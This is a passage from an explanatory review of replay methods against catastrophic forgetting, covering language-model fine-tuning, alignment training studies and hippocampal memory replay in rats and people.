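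Otherwise, A-GEM leaves the step unchanged. In the two-weight example, the corrected gradient is (0, 0.8). The rehearsed skill's loss stays level, the new loss falls by 0.64*η*, and the unrehearsed skill's loss still rises by 0.8*η*. In this example, A-GEM learns the new task faster than equally weighted replay does. But it only keeps the rehearsed skill from getting worse, while replay improved it.

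The constraint applies to the average loss over the stored examples. An earlier method, GEM, constrained the loss on each old task separately, which protected better against the worst loss on any one task but took far more computation.

Removing every conflict can make it harder to learn new tasks. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a stricter projection, which removes everything along the stored gradients, eliminates first-order forgetting, though the proof covers only tasks that those gradients represent. They tested it on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in five stages. At the end, the network scored 99.9% on the first task, compared with 67.4% after ordinary training, but only 42.7% on the last task, compared with 91.0%.

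### Rehearsing on self-generated text

Marek and colleagues compared next-token and KL replay, using either real text or text the model wrote. In their four-task experiment, the 2-million-weight model generated practice problems that looked exactly like the originals, so replay covered nearly everything the model had learned.

A second experiment was closer to ordinary language modelling. The team pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained it on several passes through 10 million tokens of mathematics. They used a strong replay penalty (*λ* = 10) and a low learning rate to minimise forgetting.

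Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the mathematics but raised its loss on the web text. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, taught it less mathematics and caused more forgetting. KL replay caused the least forgetting, and it worked as well with the model's own samples as with real pretraining text. Next-token replay caused only slightly more forgetting than KL replay.

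The two objectives performed similarly because they are closely related on self-generated text. In the earlier example, the frozen model would write "large" 60% of the time, "big" 30% and something else 10%. Averaged over many samples, the pushes from the next-token loss cancel out until the new training shifts the probabilities, exactly as with KL. The pushes don't fully cancel in a small batch, so next-token replay gives a noisier training signal than KL.

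KL replay and next-token replay can behave very differently when the replayed text comes from another source. Marek and colleagues trained Llama on about 200,000 Verilog examples. Llama's pretraining text isn't public, so they tried replaying Olmo 3's pretraining text as a substitute, as well as text Llama had generated itself. KL replay worked equally well with either kind of text, but next-token replay on the Olmo text made Llama forget more than it did with no replay.

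Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution of text as well as the Verilog. The toy probabilities show how this could happen. If the substitute text uses "big" 60% of the time and "large" 30%, next-token replay moves the model towards those proportions, even before the Verilog training has changed anything. A KL penalty uses the same text only as contexts in which to compare the old and new models. A developer without the original pretraining data can therefore do harm by using the next-token loss to replay text that seems suitable.

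### Limits set by capacity and learning rate

Replay needs spare capacity in the network. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, the 6-million-weight model that could not improve its Spanish without losing English can store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. That model had seen about 17,000 tokens per weight in pretraining. A model of the same size that had seen only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English.

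The team then fine-tuned various models until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. With weak replay, all of them reached it but forgot a great deal. Strong replay reduced forgetting, but small models and heavily trained ones failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. When a network is full, no gradient step can lower the new loss without raising the old one. In a separate comparison of models trained on mathematics, replay reduced forgetting far more than extra size did, although larger models still forgot less than smaller ones with the same starting loss.

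A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model needed more steps to learn the same amount. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, the models could learn Spanish quickly at a high learning rate without the forgetting it otherwise caused. They also forgot less if pretraining had used a high learning rate.

Most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer and a single new task. Only the Verilog run used a model with a billion weights. There is good evidence that replay can work, but Marek and colleagues did not test whether it protects the full range of a large assistant's abilities.

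### How much replay is enough?

A very small amount can be enough to protect the average. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. The models learned from 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal opinions and mathematics, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens available. If a fraction *p* of the training examples came from the pretraining set, the loss was

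*L*_mix = (1 − *p*) *L*_new + *p* *L*_pretraining

Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on held-out new text was lowest. Their rule of thumb is that 1% of pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no effect on the new task. In one run, this was about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text.

They also fitted a formula for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

*L*_after = *L*_before + *A* *D*^*β* / [(1 + *Bp*) *N*]^*α* + *E*

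Here *D* is the number of new tokens available, *N* is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. In the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying the model size by 1 + *Bp*.

That factor varies a lot with the new material. For mathematics, which was very different from the pretraining text, *B* was 9,135, so 1% replay had the same effect on forgetting as making the model 92 times larger. That replay cut the middle term of the formula by about 96%. For Wikipedia, *B* was 287, and 1% replay cut the term by about half. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia caused less forgetting even without replay, so there was less for replay to prevent.

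The 1% rule doesn't hold for every kind of further training. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model on legal text and replayed its original pretraining data at a fixed rate of 10%, but its performance across a set of tests still fell by 6.7 points. Abbes and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of each new language. In those experiments, devoting 25% of each batch to old text was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but devoting 50% was not. The much larger amount of new text may explain why these models needed more replay than the ones in the 1% experiments, since forgetting in the fitted formula grows with *D*.

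### Replay can improve the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can leave a model better at the new task, although the worked example suggests that it always slows new learning when old and new gradients conflict. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on general web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They kept the total number of training steps fixed, so any replay during fine-tuning shortened pretraining.

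With the best amount of replay, the models reached a lower loss on unseen text of the new kind. Fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much data to match that loss for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics, and 1.09 times as much for code. In a second set-up, which used a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, the largest multiple was 2.06, again for instructions. Replay helped most when the model had seen none of the new material in pretraining. For code, the benefit disappeared when the team moved three quarters of the new material into pretraining.

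Kotha and Liang also tested models with 8 billion weights. Replaying general instruction data while a Llama model learned to navigate websites improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than replaying demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset did. When a Llama model learned Basque from 200 million tokens, replaying English-style pretraining text raised its score on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

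These results are compatible with the gradient account, which describes how quickly a single step lowers the training loss. Kotha and Liang offer two hypotheses to explain them. A model that trains repeatedly on a small dataset can keep lowering its training loss while getting worse on new examples, and replaying old text may limit this overfitting. Replay may also help by reducing the jump in loss that they saw during the first few steps of fine-tuning, though it reduced the jump only slightly. Bethune and colleagues likewise found that a little pretraining data sometimes improved results on unseen text from the new domain, especially for small models.

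Like the Verilog experiment, the 8-billion-weight tests used ordinary next-token replay on substitute text, but in these tests replay helped. The findings are compatible because Kotha and Liang measured performance on the new task, while Marek and colleagues measured forgetting, and the same replay data could improve one and worsen the other.

### What an average loss can hide

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting only as the average loss on pretraining text, which weights each skill by its share of that text. If a skill accounts for 0.1% of the text and its loss rises by 1, the average rises by 0.001, which is too small to notice beside the typical 0.49% error of their fitted formula.

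Rare material also makes up little of the replay data. Kotha and Liang cite an estimate that Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. At that rate, 600,000 tokens sampled randomly from the archive would contain about 210 tokens of Basque, less than a page. Whether the model kept its ability in Basque would then depend mainly on how much the gradients from Basque text overlap with those from the rest of the sample.

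Fixed replay can also lower forgetting overall while leaving it uneven across categories of knowledge. Thede, Chen and colleagues trained the Nemotron model on German and compared forgetting across categories of general knowledge, with and without replay. The categories that were forgotten most without replay were still forgotten most with it. They then plotted forgetting with replay against forgetting without it. A slope of 1 would mean that replay lowered forgetting by the same amount in every category, leaving the gaps between categories unchanged. The slope was 0.93 at a replay share of 17% and 0.78 at 32%. The remaining gaps are one reason to choose replay examples more deliberately.

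Even a skill in the buffer can decline if the method protects only the average loss on the buffer. Suppose an A-GEM buffer holds equal numbers of examples from two skills with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new task again has the gradient (−0.6, 0.8). The average of the two skills' gradients is (0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with the new gradient is 0.1. Because this is positive, A-GEM doesn't change the step. The average loss on the buffer falls, but the first skill's loss rises by 0.6*η*, as it would with no replay.

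## How much rehearsal does alignment training already contain?

Some alignment training explicitly replays old text, as when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning in 2022. Reinforcement learning can also limit forgetting without old data, because a model that trains on its own answers usually changes less than one that imitates another model's answers. Both methods protect some skills better than others.

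### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

For answers *y* to customer prompts *x*, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*_SFT(*y* | *x*))] + *γ* E[log *π*(*z*)]

E means an average, and *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a text. The first term, *r*, is the reward model's score. The second is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for diverging from *π*_SFT, a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The last term replays passages *z* of pretraining text through next-token prediction, and *γ* sets its weight. OpenAI called the version with this term PPO-ptx, after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used.

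The KL penalty and the replay term cover different text. The penalty applies only to answers to the roughly 31,000 prompts used in reinforcement learning, all from OpenAI's customers. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. The large losses in reading comprehension and translation reported earlier came from models trained with the KL penalty but without replay, so staying close to the old model on customers' prompts was not enough to protect French translation.

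Adding pretraining text greatly reduced the losses in performance, and people liked the answers about as much as before. The PPO-ptx models overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, but still trailed it on SQuAD v2, DROP and translation. The smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although reinforcement learning otherwise made the models more truthful.

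### Replay compared with other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared replay with several other ways to reduce the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B: early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights or predictions, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and model averaging. The methods preserved more of the old skills but lowered the reward, so the team compared how much skill each preserved at a given reward.

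Model averaging had the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. It needs no old data, and simply mixes the weights from before and after reinforcement learning:

*θ*_avg = (1 − *α*) *θ*_before + *α* *θ*_after

For replay, the team drew pretraining text at random, in amounts from a quarter of the alignment data to four times as much. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample was too thin to represent every ability. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest replay sample held 1.6 billion, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining set. (They give the share as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another.)

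That explanation fits the idea that the content of the replay set decides what survives, but the experiment doesn't test that idea because every replay set was a random sample. The result may also be weak because the replay did not rehearse the conversational skills the model learned during instruction tuning. The team measured losses against the instruction-tuned model but replayed only text from before instruction tuning.

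The KL penalty also had a worse trade-off than averaging. Raising its weight from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more at the same reward. Weights below 0.05 were unusable because the model collapsed before reaching the highest reward.

Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the old skills. Lin and colleagues think this works because the lower layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that both kinds of task use. They then developed a version that uses different mixing proportions for different layers. This version raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available assistant, against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

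### Choosing which answers to rehearse

In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), Peng, Song and colleagues at Tencent tried to make rehearsal during reinforcement learning more selective. They noticed that reinforcement learning made their Chinese-language assistant, built on the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ, worse at requests it had handled well after supervised fine-tuning.

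Their method starts from the reinforcement-learning prompts and the answers the model gave before this stage began. To cover many skills, an algorithm groups the prompts by meaning, so each group roughly corresponds to a skill, such as solving algebra problems or writing a résumé. Within each group, the method keeps the highest-scoring answers to filter out bad ones. The model then trains on these answers with a small weight of 0.01 while reinforcement learning continues.

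The scores came from the team's other invention, an "advantage model", which estimates how much better an answer is than the model's expected answer to the same prompt. To measure forgetting, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the new and old answers to 1,704 test requests from the supervised stage.

| Training | New answer better | New answer worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 16.9% | 29.3% |
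| Advantage model | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Advantage model and selective rehearsal | 10.3% | 8.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the advantage model. Rehearsal added about ten wins and removed about eight losses, which could easily be chance. The number of groups made little difference to the reward. Peng and colleagues did not compare their selection with a random one of the same size, so the result is not evidence that choosing the examples mattered. The method also used only prompts already in the reinforcement-learning set, so it did not rehearse any skill missing from that set.

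### Why training on its own answers changes a model less

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question: a wrong one with probability 0.5, and three correct ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong one and double the probabilities of the others to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the answer the teacher wrote, which could be the one with probability 0.05. The KL divergence from the old model is log 2 (about 0.7) in the first case, and log 20 (about 3.0) in the second if the model learns to give only that answer.

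Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the smallest change that makes a model always right, measured by KL divergence, is to discard its wrong answers and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. They argue that reinforcement learning tends towards such small changes because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. In this sense on-policy training works like rehearsal, because the model practises its existing ways of answering while it learns the task.

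In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same prompts, and the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. The benchmark scores barely changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains came with large drops in the benchmark scores. A model that controls a robot arm showed a similar contrast.

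To find the cause, the team ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one, so it could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured only on the digits, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71%.

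Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team used the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of training text therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in four Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, and measured the average drop on the other tasks. The teacher for supervised fine-tuning was a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative drop means the other scores rose slightly.

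| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Drop elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Drop elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
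| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The result is encouraging for alignment because the other tasks included two safety tests. But the drop is an average, so a gain in mathematics could offset a loss on the safety tests.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when the Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm learned less but, in most cases, forgot similarly little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on the model's own current answers.

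### Disagreement about the cause

The two teams agree that on-policy data helps but disagree about why. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. One result is especially hard to explain by KL divergence. They had the starting model answer every prompt once, kept the correct answers, and trained on those, which caused severe forgetting. By Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, these answers come from the correct distribution closest to the old model, so under the KL account, training on them should cause little forgetting. When Chen and colleagues instead had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the forgetting was mild or absent.

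The results might still be compatible. The proof describes the distribution that the answers come from, but real training uses only a few samples from it. Repeated training on those samples at a high learning rate could push the model well beyond that distribution. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the task less well, even with more training.

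Chen and colleagues' own explanation concerns the shape of the model's distribution of answers. Supervised fine-tuning learns from samples of the target distribution, while reinforcement learning learns from samples of the model's own (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They simulated both methods with bell curves. When a single curve had to cover old knowledge and a new task, supervised fine-tuning lost slightly less of the old knowledge. Overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model began with a separate curve for each, supervised fine-tuning took probability away from the old curve, reducing the overlap by 0.12, whereas reinforcement learning moved the new curve toward the target and left the old one largely intact. A language model probably resembles the second case more closely, but a simulation with two curves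 can't establish that.

### Which abilities on-policy training protects

InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B both lost old skills while training on their own answers, so on-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. The two newer studies rewarded answers that a program could mark right or wrong. A reward model that grades style and helpfulness can keep moving a model further from its old behaviour after its answers are correct, which may be why the older experiments found more forgetting.

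The choice of prompts probably matters as well. A model trained only on mathematics problems writes no French translations or refusals during training, so it isn't rewarded for keeping those abilities. They can be protected only indirectly, by keeping changes to shared weights small. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that this indirect protection can be substantial, since models trained on chemistry questions kept their scores on unrelated benchmarks. But neither team varied the range of prompts while keeping the method fixed, which would be needed to measure how much the prompts matter.

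### Mixing alignment data into pretraining

A developer can also start the rehearsal earlier, by putting some post-training data into pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. They pretrained the smaller model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on music or general instructions, and then fine-tuned it on a different subject, as a customer might. For some models, they included part of the post-training data in pretraining, with each example appearing at most once.

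In the experiments with music data, early exposure made almost no difference to performance immediately after post-training. But after further training on chemistry, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. A developer who tested the models only before release would have missed this difference.

Extra training alone does not explain the advantage. In a second experiment, every model saw the music data exactly once, split in different proportions between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split puts some of the data in each stage.

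They explain the effect with a simplified two-layer network, in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, *ab*. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow. A network never trained on music therefore has no features specific to music, and must learn it later by altering features that other subjects use. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. If the network was trained on some music early, it has separate features for music, which the chemistry gradients do not change. Real networks are less rigid, so the theory illustrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that it operates in large models.

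Replaying 1% of general web text during post-training helped further in the smaller model. In the larger one, it did less to protect the post-trained skill but still helped preserve general performance. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (ICLR 2026) likewise reports that making relevant data a few per cent of the pretraining mixture reduces later forgetting, and that replay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) add to the effect. Feng and colleagues measured prediction loss and did not test refusals, so it remains to be shown that early safety data would make refusals last longer.

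### Removing the part of an update that does harm

A safety update can also avoid damaging old skills without replaying them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute gradients on small sets of general examples and remove from each safety update anything that points along those gradients:

*g*′ = *g* − Σⱼ (*g* · *u*ⱼ) *u*ⱼ

Here *g* is the safety gradient, and the *u*ⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. This method protects each reference skill separately, at least for small steps, whereas A-GEM, described earlier, protects only the average over its stored examples. A model with billions of weights still has plenty of other directions to learn in, though in a network with two weights, protecting two skills could leave none.

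The team trained a Llama and a Qwen model on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. As a replay baseline, they mixed in 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The scores below are for Qwen 7B after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before | Safety training only | With general examples | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
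| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Resisting misleading changes to wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Projection preserved most of the model's instruction-following ability without weakening the safety training, whereas replaying general examples diluted the safety training. However, the MMLU score was lower with projection than without it. In the supervised runs, training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples, and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither. The replay baseline used only one dataset in one proportion, so a better mixture might have narrowed the gap.

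The method still requires choosing which old skills to protect. During DPO without projection, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.6. Projection with reference examples about helpfulness raised it only to 1.9, but examples about truthfulness raised it to 3.2. The truthfulness examples did not improve the score on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, which rose most with both sets. These differences are small, but they come from changing only the reference data. The model may also have become less willing to attempt SimpleQA questions without losing the facts.

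### What developers disclose about old data

Olmo 3's training data is public, so we can see where rehearsal occurs. The instructions and worked reasoning in its later pretraining are a form of early mixing. None of the four post-training datasets consists of raw pretraining text, but safety prompts recur in three of them. They make up about 4% of the prompts in the first round of supervised fine-tuning, 5% in the second and 10% in preference optimisation. The fourth dataset, used for reinforcement learning, has no safety category. The smaller model's safety dropped during that stage, as one would expect if refusals need practice, but the larger model's did not.

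OpenAI disclosed less about InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues published the training objective, the number of prompts at each stage and a breakdown of customer requests, 45.6% of which were for generating text. But OpenAI did not release the pretraining text or say which skills the replayed sample covered, so outsiders can't check whether the abilities that recovered were the ones rehearsed most.

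Peng and colleagues named the public sources of their reinforcement-learning prompts but kept their supervised fine-tuning data private and omitted its details. Selective rehearsal was supposed to preserve the skills the model had learned from that private data.

Even a complete list of prompts would not show how much rehearsal each skill received during reinforcement learning. When each answer's reward is compared with the average for its prompt, a prompt contributes nothing if all its answers score the same. For outsiders to measure the rehearsal, a developer would also have to publish the answers and rewards from the training run.

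## How does the brain choose which memories to replay?

Rats, mice and people replay some experiences far more often than others while they rest or sleep. How much they replay an experience depends partly on how often an animal has repeated it, how familiar the place is, and how well a person has learned the material. Researchers disagree about what rule explains these effects. Experiments that interrupt brain activity during sleep suggest that replay helps memories last, but there is much less evidence that the brain's choice of which memories to replay determines which ones last.

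### Two systems that learn at different speeds

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgeon had removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, from both sides of the brain. HM could barely form memories of new events and had lost many from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Later research also found that damage to the hippocampus impairs memories of recent experiences but may do little or no harm to much older ones. Memories become stable through a process called consolidation, which in some cases takes 15 years or more.

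*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the brain first stores an event through rapid changes to connections in the hippocampus. The hippocampus can later reinstate the event's pattern of activity in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and each reinstatement slightly changes the connections there. Once enough changes build up, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus.

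On this account, the neocortex represents similar things with overlapping patterns of activity. This lets it generalise, but learning one new thing quickly could overwrite related knowledge, as happened in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. To avoid this, the neocortex has to learn slowly, through small changes interleaved with other memories. The hippocampus can learn quickly because it gives even very similar events distinct patterns, as Liu, Ranganath and O'Reilly (2024) explain in *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*.

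Hippocampal replay would then do for the neocortex roughly what a replay buffer does for an artificial network, although a language model has no separate fast-learning system to supply the examples. The theory explains why a brain would need replay but doesn't specify which memories to replay. Time for consolidation is limited, so the brain has to replay some memories later or not at all.

### How researchers observe replay

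Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. When it later rests or sleeps, the same cells sometimes fire in the same order, tracing the route at about 20 times the speed of real movement, according to *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025). This replay usually coincides with a sharp-wave ripple, a burst of fast, synchronised activity that lasts about a tenth of a second.

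To detect replay, researchers record from dozens or hundreds of place cells at once. They use the recordings from the track to learn which firing patterns go with which positions, then look for the same patterns in order while the animal is still.

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so they usually scan the brain and look for the return of a pattern of activity that appeared when the person studied a particular picture or object. They call this replay too, even when the method can't show a sequence.

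### Repetition and familiarity

Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, tested how practice and familiarity affect replay in four rats over 19 sessions. In each session, a rat ran 16 laps on one new track and between one and eight laps on another, then had two hours to sleep. It then returned to both tracks for about 15 minutes each and had another hour to sleep. The tracks were equally new on the first visit, but the rat got more practice on one, and by the second visit that track was also more familiar.

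The team counted replays of each track during the first 30 minutes of sleep after each visit and while the rat paused on the track. They also counted theta sequences, ordered bursts of place-cell firing that represent positions from just behind a moving animal to just ahead of it.

| Average per session | First visit, 16 laps | First visit, 1–8 laps | Second visit, more familiar track | Second visit, less familiar track |
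|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep replays per minute | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Awake replays | 53.1 | 9.5 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| Theta sequences | 1,546 | 263 | 1,751 | 1,702 |

During sleep after the first visit, the rats more often replayed the track on which they had run more laps. After the second visit, they more often replayed the less familiar track. The number of awake replays reversed in the same way, and it accounted for 55% of the variation in sleep replay, compared with 39% for theta sequences and 35% for time spent on the track. In most sessions, the more often an individual neuron took part in awake replay of one track rather than the other, the more it favoured that track during sleep.

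Sleep replay was less uneven than the rats' experience. On average, they ran more than four times as many laps on the first track but replayed it only 1.7 times as often. If consolidation depends on the number of replays, a rare experience would get more than its proportional share of consolidation.

The experiment can't separate the effect of extra laps from the effects of the extra time, rest and chocolate-flavoured milk that came with them, or from the effect of session order, because the rats always ran the longer session first. Huelin Gorriz and colleagues did not test the rats' memory, so the results show which experiences the rats replayed but not which they remembered.

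### Weakly learned memories

The human brain sometimes replays poorly learned material more than well-learned material. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) taught 24 people the names and parts of 15 invented satellites and then tested them. The volunteers viewed each satellite 32 times in a scanner, and the team used the scans to make a template of the hippocampal activity that each satellite evoked. The team then looked for moments during rest when the volunteers' hippocampal activity strongly matched one of the templates.

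After the test, the volunteers replayed the satellites they had remembered worst more than the others, with an average correlation of −0.145 between memory and later replay. In a second session 12 hours later, the volunteers rested before the test and did better on the satellites they had just replayed more, with an average correlation of 0.112. Both correlations are small, but they disappeared when the team shuffled the satellites' labels, which suggests that the scans were detecting replay of individual satellites.

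The first correlation showed more replay for weaker memories. This counts against the possibility that the second correlation arose only because strong memories come to mind more often and also lead to better test scores. Schapiro and colleagues still caution that neither correlation proves that replay improves memory. Replay was correlated with improvement between the two sessions only in the 12 people who had slept between them.

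This seems to conflict with the rats' first visit, when more practice led to more replay. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that replay may rise and then fall as a memory gets stronger, because a very weak memory may be too weak to replay and a very strong one may not need it. Their volunteers had trained until they got about two thirds of the answers right, so their memories may have been past the peak, while those of a rat that had run a single lap may not have reached it. Neither study covered a wide enough range of memory strength to test this.

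The brain may also choose memories differently before a decision than after a reward. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, had people alternate between two imaginary worlds, choosing paths that led to changing rewards. Just before a choice, people replayed the available paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After the reward, they replayed paths more if they had visited them less in the recent past. The first pattern would help with planning, and the second would help preserve memories that new experience might disturb.

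### Gain and need

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, proposed one rule that could cover many of these patterns. They treat each replay as a chance to update an animal's estimate of how much reward an action will bring. The best memory to replay is the one whose update would most increase the reward the animal can expect from where it is now. This increase is the product of two quantities:

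priority = gain × need

Gain is the improvement in the animal's choices at the place it replays. If *π*_old(*a*) and *π*_new(*a*) are the probabilities of choosing action *a* there before and after the update, and *Q*_new(*a*) is the updated value of that action, then

gain = Σₐ *π*_new(*a*) *Q*_new(*a*) − Σₐ *π*_old(*a*) *Q*_new(*a*)

Need is the number of times the animal can expect to visit that place in the future, with later visits counting for less.

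Suppose a rat turns left or right equally often at a junction it seldom visits, and then finds food on the right. Replaying the discovery would raise the value of turning right to 10, leave the value of turning left at 4, and make the rat turn right 90% of the time. The gain is (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) − (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4), or 2.4. The table compares this junction with two on the rat's daily route.

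| Place | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom-visited junction with new food | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Daily junction where one turn is slightly better | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Daily junction with nothing left to learn | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The rat should first replay the small improvement on its daily route, because it will use that improvement often. It should not replay the third junction at all, however often it goes there. This fits the finding that rats replay a familiar track less, because they have less left to learn about it. The rule explains less about the satellite experiment, where remembering a part or a code name did not lead to any rewarded choice.

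The original theory also assumes that the animal already knows how its environment works, so it leaves out the value of exploring. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) illustrates this with two options. One is known to pay off 51% of the time, and the other has an expected payoff of 50% but is very uncertain. Under the original theory, replay favours the known option. But trying the uncertain one could reveal that it is much better. If its true payoff rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, one success would raise the estimate to 67%. One failure would lower it to 33%, and the animal could then go back to the known option. The expected payoff on the next try would be 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 51%, or about 59%, so the animal gives up one percentage point now to gain about eight on the next try. Antonov and Dayan extend gain and need to include the value of such discoveries,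 and in their simulations replay can then favour the uncertain option.

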